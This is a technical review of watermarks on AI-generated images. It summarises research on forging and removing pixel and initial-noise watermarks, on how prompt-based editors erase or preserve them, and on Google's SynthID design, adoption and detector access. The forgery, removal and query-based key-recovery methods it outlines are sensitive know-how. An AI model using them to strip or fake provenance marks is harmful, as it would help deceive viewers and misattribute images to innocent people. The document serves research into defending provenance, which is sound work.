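Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, replaced the watermark decoder with a general judge of clean images. Their network gives an image x a single score, R(x). They trained it on pairs made from the same photograph, one clean (x⁺) and one with an artificial pattern of waves, lines or noise added (x⁻). The probability that the network assigns to the clean version being better is

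P(x⁺ preferred to x⁻) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(x⁺) − R(x⁻))))

Training raises this probability. Developers train language models on human preferences in a similar way, and this training can also produce paraphrasers that evade text watermarks.

The network is trained without real watermarks, but it learns to give low scores to patterns that many pixel watermarks resemble. The researchers gradually altered one marked image to raise its score, then subtracted the cleaned image from the marked one to estimate the watermark. They could then add this estimate to an unrelated picture. They needed neither the watermarking software nor a detector.

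Comparing pairs of images was essential. A network trained to sort images into "clean" and "corrupted" barely worked, because the two versions of a photograph are so alike that no single cut-off separates all clean images from all corrupted ones. The researchers also trained the network on slightly altered versions of the corrupted images. Without these, its gradients tended to add new patterns instead of removing the watermark. Training on real watermarks worked less well than training on artificial patterns, apparently because the real watermarks were less varied.

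The team tested four pixel watermarks on 100 images each. In the table, a successful removal lowers the share of correct bits to about 50%, and a successful forgery raises it to nearly 100%.

| Watermark | Bits correct after removal | Bits correct after forgery |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 82% | 100% |
| MBRS | 64% | 83% |
| TrustMark | 60% | 61% |
| Video Seal | 49% | 83% |

A detector could still flag the average MBRS image after removal. MBRS carries 256 bits, so 64% accuracy means about 164 correct bits, when chance would give 128, give or take 8. If unmarked images match the bits like coin flips, a detector that allows one false positive in 10,000 needs only about 158. The method's advantage is that it damages the picture less, though it can blur natural fine texture, such as the surface of water. Its cleaned images averaged 31.2 decibels against the unmarked originals, compared with 25.4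 for a version of DiffPure that used FLUX.

### Forgery

A forged watermark can make a real photograph look AI-generated. If a news agency uses watermarks to vouch for its photographs, a forger could also make a fake look authentic. Forgery is often easier than complete removal, since a forger needs only enough correct bits to pass the detection threshold.

Watermarks that barely depend on the picture are the easiest to copy. Averaging 100 images with the same message forged CIN perfectly and got 91% of MBRS's bits right, but it got only 59% right for Video Seal, whose pattern varies with the image. Souček and colleagues copied Video Seal more successfully from a single image because its decoder's output depends little on the picture underneath. TrustMark resisted this attack, possibly because its decoder's output depends more on the picture. The researchers recommend training decoders to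 reject a mark that came from a different image.

Their method can't forge an initial-noise watermark, which affects the objects in a scene and where they are. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) forged this kind of watermark using one marked image and an unrelated image model, without access to the provider's model. They used the unrelated model to estimate the marked image's starting noise, then altered another picture until its estimated noise was similar. The provider's detector often accepted the result.

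Gaussian Shading can identify individual users, so a forged watermark can get an image attributed to an innocent customer. With the most processing the team tried, the detector attributed the image to the wrong person for every forgery aimed at Stable Diffusion XL and 95% of those aimed at FLUX.1. For Tree-Ring, the success rates were 99% and 23%. These forgeries changed the picture substantially, by about 25 brightness levels per pixel. The same method can also remove a watermark by aiming for the opposite of the estimated noise, so keeping a detector's model secret doesn't fully prevent forgery or removal.

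### Ordinary guidance settings

Ordinary guidance does not target watermarks. Pixel watermarks and those added by a retrained decoder enter the image after the guided steps, so only a watermark in the initial noise has to survive those steps.

When the detector runs generation backwards, it uses the estimate for an empty prompt, ε(x_t, ∅), whereas generation used the guided estimate. At any point on the path, the two differ by s · (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)), so a higher guidance scale s makes the recovered noise less accurate.

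Wen and colleagues tested whether this error hides the Tree-Ring watermark by varying Stable Diffusion 2's guidance scale from 2 to 18, a wider range than the 5 to 15 that usually works best. The error grew, but the watermark remained reliably detectable even at 18, on average across untouched images and six kinds of alteration, including rotation, cropping and compression. Users can therefore choose how closely an image should follow the prompt without losing the watermark.

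Tree-ring watermarks may be less robust in newer image models. Umrajkar and Singh (2025), in *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks*, tested FLUX.1-dev at one moderate guidance scale. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught every unaltered marked image, with or without the prompt. Blur and noise did far more harm. The detector flags an image when its recovered pattern lies within about 37.0 units of the secret rings. Without the prompt, unaltered images averaged 22.8 units, but blurred ones averaged 37.5 and noisy ones 38.7, both outside the limit. Knowing the prompt didn't help with the damaged images. Umrajkar and Singh mainly blame FLUX's training, which favours fast generation over accurate reversal.

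### A defence against detector queries

A remover who can't see a detector's internals may still learn its secrets from its answers. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) studied this risk for initial-noise watermarks that store their code in the signs of the noise values. Earlier researchers had found these marks vulnerable because the signs of values close to zero are easy to flip. Lee and Chang proposed hiding the code behind a secret rotation, a fixed way of mixing all the values together, so that a remover wouldn't know which changes matter.

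Lee and Chang showed that an attacker can recover the rotation by sending the detector a large batch of randomly altered copies and analysing the results. For a latent the size of Stable Diffusion 2.1's, their simulation used about 268 million queries and took 23 hours on five graphics processors. The recovered directions had an average similarity of 0.87 to 0.99 to the true ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.008. At one query a second, a single account would need eight and a half years, but because no query depends on an earlier result, a thousand accounts could finish in about three days. Every later image with the same secret rotation would then be easy to attack.

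The defence adds a new rotation for each image. Half of the code stores a random number, protected by the long-term rotation. The detector uses that number to rebuild the image's rotation and check the other half. It tolerates more errors in the stored number than in the half it checks. A remover who doesn't know the rotations can't target one half rather than the other, so the checked half almost always fails first. The detector's answers therefore reveal almost nothing about the secret long-term rotation.

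Lee and Chang proved that, for a change of size r to the starting noise,

chance of removal by any efficient method ≤ chance of removal by random noise of size √2 · r + a negligible amount

The factor of √2 arises because a remover might at best concentrate the change in half of the dimensions. Random noise spreads over all of them, so it needs twice the energy, or √2 times the size, to have the same effect on that half.

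In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the recovery attack revealed nothing useful about the new scheme's long-term rotation. Flipping the values closest to zero removed the mark in 8% of images at the largest change tested, the same share as adding random noise. The mark survived all the regeneration tests, and the detector found it in 93% of images after the heaviest JPEG compression. Adding the mark took about 0.1 seconds per image, while generating the image took 2.5 seconds.

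The everyday changes in those tests were compression and noise. Cropping and rotation could be harder, since Gesny and colleagues found that both left Gaussian Shading, another mark stored in the starting noise, with no reliable capacity. The proof also assumes that the remover chooses all the queries in advance. Lee and Chang say that someone who adapts each query to earlier answers could probably recover the image's own rotation and then the long-term one. They suggest limiting queries per account and watching for suspicious sequences, which would slow such a remover but offers no mathematical guarantee.

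## Prompt-based image editing and the watermarks that survive it

When a user asks an image editor to swap a dog for a cat, the editor often redraws the picture, and the new version may lack the original's watermark. Two experiments from autumn 2026 measured this incidental loss and got very different results. In September, *One Prompt Is Enough* reported that commercial editors badly damaged three older pixel watermarks. In October, Lee and Cho's *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing* found that seven of eight initial-noise watermarks remained detectable in at least 98.6% of images after an ordinary edit by a research tool.

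### Three pixel watermarks in six commercial editors

*One Prompt Is Enough* covers three versions of OpenAI's GPT Image and three of Google's Nano Banana. The researchers chose 100 photographs, some full of texture, some with large flat areas and some containing text. They watermarked the photographs with DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN or DwtDct, a close relative of DwtDctSvd, and kept only images whose message decoded correctly. They then asked each editor once per image to recreate it faithfully. The six editors returned 1,800 images.

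The table shows each watermark's bit error rate and how close the edited images were to the watermarked ones, in decibels (higher is closer).

| Editor | DwtDct | DwtDctSvd | RivaGAN | Average | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 14.0 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 15.1 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 17.0 |
| Nano Banana | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 20.5 |
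| Nano Banana Pro | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 25.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 30.3 |

GPT Image 1 erased almost all of every watermark message, but it also changed the pictures most. Its score of 14.0 decibels means that a typical pixel changed by about 51 brightness levels, even though the model was told to change nothing. The scenes stayed recognisable. Nano Banana 2 changed a typical pixel by only about 8 levels, but 41% of the DwtDct bits recovered from its output were still wrong.

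Suppose each message has 32 bits and a detector needs 23 correct, the threshold Zhao and colleagues used for a 1% false-positive rate. If the bit errors fell at random, the detector would still catch more than 99% of RivaGAN images after Nano Banana 2 edited them, about two thirds of DwtDctSvd images and about a tenth of DwtDct images. After GPT Image 1, it would catch between 1% and 4% of each, hardly more than the share of unwatermarked images it would flag by mistake. Real errors may cluster in certain images, so these figures are rough estimates.

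Newer editors preserved more of the watermarks. The average error rate fell with each new version from both companies, while the images became more faithful to the originals. An editor that copies fine detail more accurately probably copies some of the watermark too. Only DwtDct did not follow this pattern, and its error rate stayed near 0.41 in all three Google editors.

The main request included wording about hidden signals, so the editors might have been following instructions. To check this, the researchers reran the request with parts removed, using DwtDct on Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2. On Nano Banana 2, leaving out any one part, including the wording about hidden signals, changed the error rate by at most 0.0023. A minimal request to recreate the image gave error rates of about 0.42 on both editors. A filter that blocks requests to remove watermarks therefore wouldn't prevent this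 loss.

That check used DwtDct, the most fragile of the three watermarks. Ordinary noise-reduction software also caused errors in 41% of its message, and changing the contrast caused errors in 46%. RivaGAN better shows how AI editing differs from ordinary image processing. Blurring caused no errors in its message and noise reduction caused 2%, compared with 36% for GPT Image 2. The researchers didn't test whether the prompt's wording matters for RivaGAN or calculate the statistical uncertainty of any of these differences.

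An edited file can also gain a new record of origin. The researchers examined 100 outputs from each company and found signs of C2PA metadata in all of them, though they couldn't verify the signatures. Someone who checks such a file might learn which company's editor last changed the picture but not which system first made it.

### The information bottleneck

*One Prompt Is Enough* explains the loss as an information bottleneck. The editor converts the marked image into an internal representation Z, then draws a new image y from Z. Since y depends on the hidden message b only through Z,

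I(b; y) ≤ I(b; Z)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. To redraw a scene, the editor needs to know about objects, layout and colours. If Z leaves out the faint pattern that carries the message, no later step can restore it.

This puts a limit on every decoder. If the new image retains I bits of information about one bit of the message, then

bit error rate ≥ h⁻¹(1 − I)

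where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) measures the uncertainty of a guess that is wrong with probability q, and h⁻¹ is the reverse calculation, for q up to 0.5. If a tenth of a bit survives, the best possible decoder still gets at least 32% of bits wrong. If a hundredth survives, it gets at least 44% wrong.

The bottleneck would also explain why the wording of the request made so little difference. A request can change how the editor draws the picture, but it can't restore information missing from Z.

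The argument assumes that Z holds little information about the message, which is most of what it is meant to explain. OpenAI and Google don't publish enough about their editors for outsiders to check this assumption. The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the minimum information that survived from the error rate. RivaGAN's error rate of 0.12 after Nano Banana 2 means that at least 0.46 bits remained for each bit of its message, so this editor's bottleneck is fairly wide.

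*Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) looked more directly at what image-editing models discard. The researchers added ring-shaped patterns to the low, middle or high frequencies of 1,000 images, then edited copies with and without the patterns. Editing tended to erase patterns in the middle and high frequencies, which hold fine detail, but largely spared those in the low frequencies, which hold broad changes in brightness and colour. The researchers suggest that image generators learn a scene's overall structure better than its fine detail.

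Changes in high frequencies only partly explain how commercial editors damage watermarks. Across the 1,800 images in *One Prompt Is Enough*, these changes had a correlation of 0.32 with the bit error rate and accounted for about a tenth of its variation.

### Eight initial-noise watermarks in five research editors

Lee and Cho used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images from 100 captions and watermarked them with eight methods. Unlike the other seven, ZoDiac adds its watermark to a finished image by estimating the starting noise, changing it, and generating the image again.

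The five editors were Prompt-to-Prompt, a more accurate version of it, InfEdit, and FlowEdit running on two different image models. Each editor changed an object, the background, a colour or other attribute, a pose or shape, and the overall style, at four strengths, which produced about 80,000 edited images. Lee and Cho also applied seven further changes to the edited images, including compression, blur and brightness, and tested detection after each one separately.

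The table gives results at the main editing strength, with ranges across the five editors. The separation score d′ measures how clearly the detector distinguishes marked from unmarked images before editing.

| Watermark | d′ before editing | Caught after one edit | Caught after an edit and a further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 4.1 | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 8.0 | 98.6–100% | 82–91% |
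| PRC | 9.6 | 99.4–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 10.7 | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR | 20.7 | 100% | 99.1–99.7% |
| TAG-WM | 22.6 | 100% | 99.7–99.9% |
| T2SMark | 23.4 | 100% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Gaussian Shading | not available | 100% | 99.8–99.9% |

Gaussian Shading gets much of its strength from repeating each bit of its message. A 256-bit message, scrambled with a secret key, sets the signs of the 16,384 starting noise values, so each bit is carried by 64 values and the detector recovers it by majority vote. If an edit flipped 40% of the signs at random, the vote would still recover more than 90% of the bits correctly, and detection requires only 147 of the 256.

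PRC, the cryptographic watermark from *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, gives up some of this robustness to be harder to notice. Its signs look random, but the key identifies small groups of them whose product is positive more often than chance allows. If an edit flips each sign with probability p, this surplus of positive products shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2p)^t for groups of t signs. Larger groups therefore make the watermark easier to damage, although they also make it harder to notice. With p = 0.3 and t = 3, only about 6% of the surplus remains, so the detector has to combine many groups to find it.

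Gaussian Shading has a different drawback. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* reports that using one fixed key makes images from the same prompt visibly alike, because they all start from the same region of noise. Lee and Cho used a new key for every image, which avoids the problem, but a provider that did the same would have to work out which key to check.

The detectors were set for a 1% false-positive rate, but the actual rates on unedited images ranged from 0.8% for TAG-WM to 3.4% for PRC. Recalibrating the thresholds lowered the combined detection rates by at most about four percentage points and barely changed the ranking. Lee and Cho didn't measure false positives on unmarked images that had been through an editor.

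Stronger edits made the watermarks harder to detect. With FlowEdit on Stable Diffusion 3, detection averaged 44% for Tree-Ring, 88% for PRC and 99.9% for Gaussian Shading at the main strength, and 17%, 65% and 99.6% at the strongest setting. These averages cover the edited image alone and the seven further changes.

### What the separation score predicts

Lee and Cho define the score as

d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / √((v₁ + v₀) / 2)

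where m₁ and m₀ are the average detector scores of marked and unmarked images, and v₁ and v₀ are the variances. It gives the distance between the two groups in units of their typical spread. It resembles the ratio LD/s in the regeneration theorem, but describes a real detector instead of the best possible one.

If both groups formed bell curves of equal width, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would again be 2.33 units above the unmarked average. Tree-Ring's marked images average 4.05 units above the unmarked ones, so the detector should catch about 96% of them, compared with the 98% it actually caught.

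Lee and Cho then edited each image five times with InfEdit, using each output as the input to the next edit. The table shows the results for two of the watermarks.

| Latest edit | Tree-Ring caught | Tree-Ring d′ | PRC caught | PRC d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 4.05 | 100% | 9.62 |
| Object | 77% | 2.83 | 100% | 5.54 |
| Style | 40% | 1.86 | 100% | 4.38 |
| Background | 21% | 1.48 | 100% | 3.91 |
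| Colour or other attribute | 12% | 1.18 | 100% | 3.40 |
| Pose or shape | 6% | 0.92 | 100% | 3.09 |

After the first edit, the six watermarks with usable scores kept between 56% and 70% of their original d′. Tree-Ring started with only a small margin above the detection threshold, so a similar proportional loss quickly pushed its images below it. By the fifth edit, ZoDiac's detection rate had fallen to 77% and HSTR's to 98%, while the other five watermarks were still at 100%.

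A watermark can weaken substantially while its detection rate stays at 100%. PRC's detector caught every image after five edits, although d′ had fallen by two thirds. When Lee and Cho then changed the brightness, the detector caught only 52% of the images, compared with 83% of images with the same brightness change but no edits. They tested one editor, one order of edits and about 100 images per watermark, so other sequences could give different rates.

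The d′ before editing correctly separates the weakest watermarks from the middle group and the strongest. It also helps predict what happens when a designer makes a watermark stronger. Lee and Cho embedded Tree-Ring and HSTR at five strengths and edited the images with three editors. In all six combinations of watermark and editor, a stronger mark had a higher d′ after editing but also changed the original image more.

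The score is less reliable for predicting the detection rate of an unfamiliar watermark. When Lee and Cho fitted a curve to every watermark except Tree-Ring, its predictions for Tree-Ring were wrong by 26 percentage points on average. Real scores also don't always follow a bell curve. If they did, PRC's d′ of 3.09 would imply a detection rate of about 78%, but its actual rate was 100%. The benchmark has no suitable set of scores from unmarked images for calculating Gaussian Shading's d′.

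### Why the two studies disagree

The kind of watermark probably matters most, since the same three pixel watermarks also fail in InstructPix2Pix, an early research editor. *Robust-Wide* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports bit error rates after editing of 49% for DwtDct, 48% for DwtDctSvd and 41% for RivaGAN, close to those for GPT Image 1. Using the same editor, Lu and colleagues found that detectors set to a 0.1% false-positive rate caught each watermark at most 6% of the time.

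An editor can drop a faint pixel pattern without changing the scene, but it has to keep much of the layout that an initial-noise watermark helps set. Lee and Cho earlier called this idea the semantic imprinting hypothesis. As *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (2026) states it, a watermark survives an edit if a detector could read it reliably beforehand and the features the editor preserves carry its signal.

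The hypothesis fits the results, but researchers haven't identified which features carry the signal. Lee and Cho checked whether watermarks survive because edits avoid the parts of the picture the detector relies on most. Knowing how much the edited area overlapped with those parts hardly improved their predictions of survival. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* proposes measuring how often an edit preserves a mark that was detectable beforehand. The hypothesis would be weaker if marks that were easier to read before editing survived no more often than others.

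The research editing tools may also have helped the watermarks survive. Prompt-to-Prompt runs generation backwards to estimate the original's starting noise, then builds the edited image from that noise, so it could copy the watermark into the edited image. This can't be the whole explanation, because InfEdit and FlowEdit don't estimate the starting noise, and seven watermarks also survived them. Tree-Ring did worst under Prompt-to-Prompt.

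Watermarks are also less likely to survive when an editor redraws more of the picture. UltraEdit, another research editor, can change either the whole picture or only a selected region. In tests by Lu and colleagues, detectors caught 99.6% of marks from MBRS, a pixel watermark, and 98.8% of StegaStamp's after edits to a selected region, but only 7.5% and 51% after edits to the whole picture. Commercial editors can redraw far more than the user wants, as GPT Image 1 did when asked to change nothing.

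*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for initial-noise marks. Across 20 kinds of edit, the watermark survived more often when the edited images were closer to the originals. The rank correlation between similarity and survival was 0.75 for Tree-Ring and 0.76 for Gaussian Shading, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.

Neither of the autumn studies tested initial-noise watermarks in a commercial editor, so they don't show that Gaussian Shading would survive an edit in GPT Image. They also left out SynthID, Stable Signature and the newer pixel watermarks trained to survive editing.

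### Watermarks trained to survive editing

Developers already train pixel watermarks to survive changes such as cropping and compression, but adding an AI editor to that training is difficult. To improve the encoder, the software has to trace each decoding error back through every step of the editor, which takes too much memory.

Hu and colleagues trained their watermark, Robust-Wide, with an image editor, tracing the errors back through only the last three of the editor's 20 steps. After editing by InstructPix2Pix, 2.7% of the watermark's bits were wrong, compared with 50% when it was trained without the editor. Training moved the mark towards outlines and backgrounds. Robust-Wide also worked with editors not used in training, although the error rate rose to 9.3% with one of them, MagicBrush. The message remained readable after three edits in a row.

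Errors were most common where an edit had changed the image most. Hu and colleagues argue that losing the mark may then be acceptable, because the result is close to a new work. That is reasonable for copyright, but a provenance watermark should still show that the new picture came from AI.

*JIGMARK* (2024) trains its watermark on pairs of images from before and after a diffusion model has processed them. This doesn't require tracing errors through the editor, so the training can also use closed editors. At a 1% false-positive rate, the watermark was detected more than three times as often as the leading alternatives. According to Lu and colleagues, it can't carry an arbitrary message.

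Lu and colleagues trained VINE with blur as a substitute for image editing because blur takes less compute and, like editing, removes middle and high frequencies. In a simple early version, adding blur to the training raised detection from 64% to 81% after InstructPix2Pix and from 33% to 62% after UltraEdit, but made the watermark more visible. They regained image quality by building the encoder from an existing image generator, then trained it further with InstructPix2Pix. The strongest version's watermark survived 97% of edits by InstructPix2Pix, 95% by MagicBrush and 87% by UltraEdit, at a 0.1% false-positive rate. When a video model animated the pictures, detection in the resulting frames fell to 36%.

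VINE did much worse with a newer editor. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with FLUX.1 Kontext, a large model that follows written instructions. The detector caught VINE in only 24% of edited bedroom pictures, 42% of church pictures and 65% of general photographs, even at a more lenient 1% false-positive rate. It caught the watermark in almost all pictures edited with DiffusionCLIP, an older editor. A watermark trained against today's editors may therefore need retraining when new ones appear, and retraining can't protect images already in circulation.

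### Editors trained to keep the watermark

Wu and colleagues proposed changing the editor instead. During training, their method, SafeMark, edits each marked image twice, once with an unchanged copy of the editor and once with the version in training. It then adjusts the second version to reduce

a · (difference between the two edits) + b · max(0, τ − decoding accuracy)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims and τ is the target accuracy. The first part keeps the edit close to what the user would otherwise have received, and the second penalises lost bits. The editor needs the watermark's decoder only during training.

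For FLUX.1 Kontext, the researchers trained an add-on with about 0.2% as many parameters as the editor. It acts only in the last 6 of 28 steps, after the editor has determined the layout. In a preliminary test, an add-on that acted in every step also preserved the watermark, but the editor no longer made some of the requested changes.

SafeMark raised detection rates from 16–75% to 97.8–100% across three watermarks and three kinds of picture. The edits matched their instructions about as well as before, although some fine textures, such as brush strokes and rain, became softer.

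Wu and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the editor achieved its detection rates by stamping the same message on every image it produced. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of edited images that had no watermark before editing. When an image carried a new random message, SafeMark preserved between 92% and 99% of its bits.

The team also tried the reverse approach, leaving the editor alone and retraining the decoder on edited images. Even with up to 3,200 examples, the retrained decoders detected no more than 23% of watermarks in bedroom pictures. They memorised the training images instead of learning a rule that worked on new ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the original editor erases the watermark's information. The result supports this but doesn't prove it, since all the examples came from the same 50 pictures.

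The tests used only 30 marked pictures for each combination of editor, watermark and kind of picture. The researchers also trained a separate version of the editor for each combination. A public service would receive images with many watermarks, and it would need its competitors' decoders to train its editor on their watermarks. Anyone running an open-weight editor could keep using the original version.

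A simpler option for a company that has the watermark's encoder is to read the message, edit the picture as usual and write the message back. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, this preserved the message more accurately than SafeMark and changed the pictures less. However, the decoder returns a string of bits even for an unmarked image, so the company would write a meaningless message into that image unless it first checked for a watermark.

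Both methods also preserve forgeries. Wu and colleagues forged watermarks without the genuine encoder by making tiny changes to images so that the decoder detected a watermark. For two of the three watermarks, SafeMark kept the forged mark detectable in every test image. An editor that preserves watermarks can therefore preserve a false claim of origin as reliably as a true one.

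## SynthID image watermarks in use and under test

Most of the public evidence on how well SynthID's image watermark survives editing comes from Google, which developed it. Outside researchers can download StegaStamp or TrustMark and run thousands of images through their detectors, but Google keeps SynthID's neural networks private. In October 2025, SynthID's verification service was still open only to trusted testers.

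### How SynthID marks an image

Google DeepMind (2023) launched SynthID as a pair of networks trained together, and Gowal and colleagues later set out the goal of that training. The software adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

error(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + error(g(τ(x)), unmarked)

while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where x is an image, f is the encoder, g is the detector and τ is a random everyday change, such as a crop. The first term is large when the detector misses a marked image after the change, and the second is large when it flags an unmarked one. The limit ε caps d, the visible difference between the image and its marked copy.

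No formula measures d reliably. TrustMark and an early version of Video Seal did well on standard similarity scores, although human raters often noticed flaws in the marked images. Google therefore relies on people. During development, team members tried to tell a marked copy from its original, and the team aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to chance. Outside raters saw only one version and looked for visible flaws, since the public doesn't normally have the original.

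Logos, pixel art and black-and-white photographs are among the harder images to mark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues say that a provider can leave nearly uniform images unmarked. Small AI edits to a photograph, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, may also go unmarked, according to Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025).

SynthID's detector produces one score for whether a watermark is present and a separate score for each bit of the message it carries. Many research watermarks have no separate detection score, so their detectors count how many bits match a known message. SynthID's presence score lets it detect a badly damaged watermark even when the message is unreadable.

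### Google's published results

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 everyday changes, first at random strengths and then at the harshest strength in each range. Each detector had a single threshold, set to flag 0.1% of unmarked images on average under the harshest changes. The table compares SynthID-O with StegaStamp and two watermarks from Meta, WAM and Video Seal 1.0.

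| Changes | SynthID-O | WAM | Video Seal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, random strength | 99.98% | 91% | 89% | 72% |
| All, harshest strength | 99.7% | 83% | 77% | 67% |
| Geometric changes, harshest strength | 99.97% | 76% | 52% | 16% |
| Several changes combined, harshest strength | 98% | 56% | 31% | 27% |

StegaStamp did well against added noise and loss of image quality but failed most of the geometric tests, much as it had failed rotation in *WAVES*. In a separate study with human raters, it produced the most visible flaws and SynthID-O the fewest. The team collected 10,000 ratings per watermark for that study, using 1,000 generated images, and half of the ratings were for the marked versions.

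The message is more fragile than the detection score. After changes of random strength, the decoder read 99.59% of SynthID-O's bits correctly. If the errors were spread evenly, only about 57% of the 136-bit messages would be read without error. The real share is probably higher because errors cluster in heavily altered images. Under the harshest combined changes, about 14 bits per message were wrong, so a provider that wants to identify a model or customer needs to build redundancy into the message. Detecting SynthID-O by counting correct bits, instead of using the separate detection score, lowered the detection rate for these images from 98% to about 92%.

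SynthID-O had an advantage in this comparison because its developers chose the 30 changes and built the watermark to withstand them, while the developers of the competing watermarks had prepared for different changes. The results are therefore good evidence that SynthID survives phone and social media editing, but weaker evidence of how far it outperforms the others. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust to weak, off-the-shelf regeneration models, but they publish no detection rates for images regenerated by these or stronger models.

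### The threat model and what Google keeps secret

Google's threat model covers attackers who want to remove a watermark, forge one or change its message, and those who want to steal the networks or secret keys that would make those tasks easier. An attacker with both the unmarked original and the marked copy has a large advantage, because the difference between them is the watermark. Google can keep these pairs private when it marks its own images, but a partner that adds SynthID to its own output has access to both versions.

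Several defences aim to stop attackers from learning the watermark pattern by comparing images. The same prompt and random seed should always return an identical marked image, so that repeating a request doesn't produce two differently marked copies. Similar but not identical images should receive different marks. Training also penalises marks that still work when copied to another image, the method Souček and colleagues used to forge several other watermarks.

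The published account leaves out the design of the networks, their weights and any test results for the version in Google's own products. Secrecy is part of the defence because, according to Gowal and colleagues, the detector is particularly easy to defeat with an open copy. Releasing one version could also put at risk any private versions similar enough for the same attack to work on them.

Google can update the detector at any time, but it can't change marks on images that people have already downloaded. A weakness in the encoder therefore lasts as long as those images circulate. Each new encoder also adds another kind of mark for the detector to recognise, which takes more computing power and makes it harder to decide what counts as a match.

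### Adoption and the optional visible mark

Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID by May 2026, along with 60,000 years of audio, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026). By 7 October, the number of images and videos had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). If both round numbers are close to the true totals, SynthID marked roughly 570 million images and videos a day between those dates.

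Some of SynthID's growth has come from partners. OpenAI adopted it on 19 May 2026 for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. OpenAI had attached provenance metadata to images since 2024 and had used a visible mark on Sora videos. Gowal and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI had announced an invisible image watermark but hadn't released one. Nvidia has also adopted SynthID, and Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that support for Apple's models would follow soon.

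Checking images is simpler when several companies use SynthID, because one detector can cover them all. But a method that defeats SynthID could also work on images from all of those companies.

In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible mark from most of its AI-generated media. *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the invisible SynthID mark would stay. The option covers images, videos and songs, except in countries whose laws require a visible mark, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI generated media* (2026). TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) quotes Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, describing the change as a balance between creative control and safety.

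A visible mark never offered much protection against deliberate deception, because anyone can crop it out or paint over it, but it did inform people who had no reason to suspect an image. Without it, viewers learn that an image is AI-generated only if they or a platform check it. Google still attaches C2PA metadata, but a screenshot removes it, leaving the hidden watermark as the only signal in the file.

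### Claims and tests from outside Google

In April 2026 a developer published code and claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID. Google replied that the code didn't work as claimed. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, pointed out that neither side had produced a rigorous third-party test. The code might have defeated the watermark, or only appeared to while missing the real signal.

To settle the dispute, an independent tester would need to run a large set of marked images through Google's detector before and after the processing, measure the damage to the images, and compare the processing with ordinary edits that do equal damage. If the mark disappears only when the image is ruined, that would support Google's position. Neither the published code nor the denial provides this evidence, so the claim remains unproven.

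Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) presents the watermark as strong but not as a solution to AI misinformation. Google's figures support calling it strong against everyday edits, but they don't cover regeneration by another AI model.

Cropping or compressing an image distorts a pixel watermark but leaves much of it in place, and SynthID's detector is trained to recognize distorted patterns. Regenerating the image with another AI model creates new pixels, which may not contain the pattern. Zhao and colleagues' theorem implies that better training can't completely remove this weakness.

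*MarkNull* reports a 100% success rate in removing SynthID's watermark while preserving high image quality, but the figure comes from the researchers who built the remover.

The consequences of losing a watermark depend partly on which model redraws the image. Google marks all its AI-generated images, and OpenAI now marks its own, so an image that passes through either company's editor should gain a new SynthID mark even if it loses the old one. The new mark would show that AI had produced or edited the image, but not which system first made it. An image redrawn by a model that doesn't add watermarks would not gain a new mark.

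### Public access to the detector

Google opened its detector in stages. In November 2025, it let anyone check an image for Google's mark in the Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). In May 2026, it said it would add checks to Search and the Chrome browser. It planned an API for trusted business partners but still offered none to the public. Whitwam, in *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*, explained that making scans too easy could help people trying to get around the mark.

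OpenAI moved towards open access faster than Google. It previewed a public checker when it adopted SynthID in May and added a programming interface on 31 July. The checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs but looks only for signals from OpenAI's own products. Google released a broader detector to everyone on 7 October. According to Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, this detector can show which parts of a partly edited image carry a mark, and Google's services handle more than a million detection requests a day.

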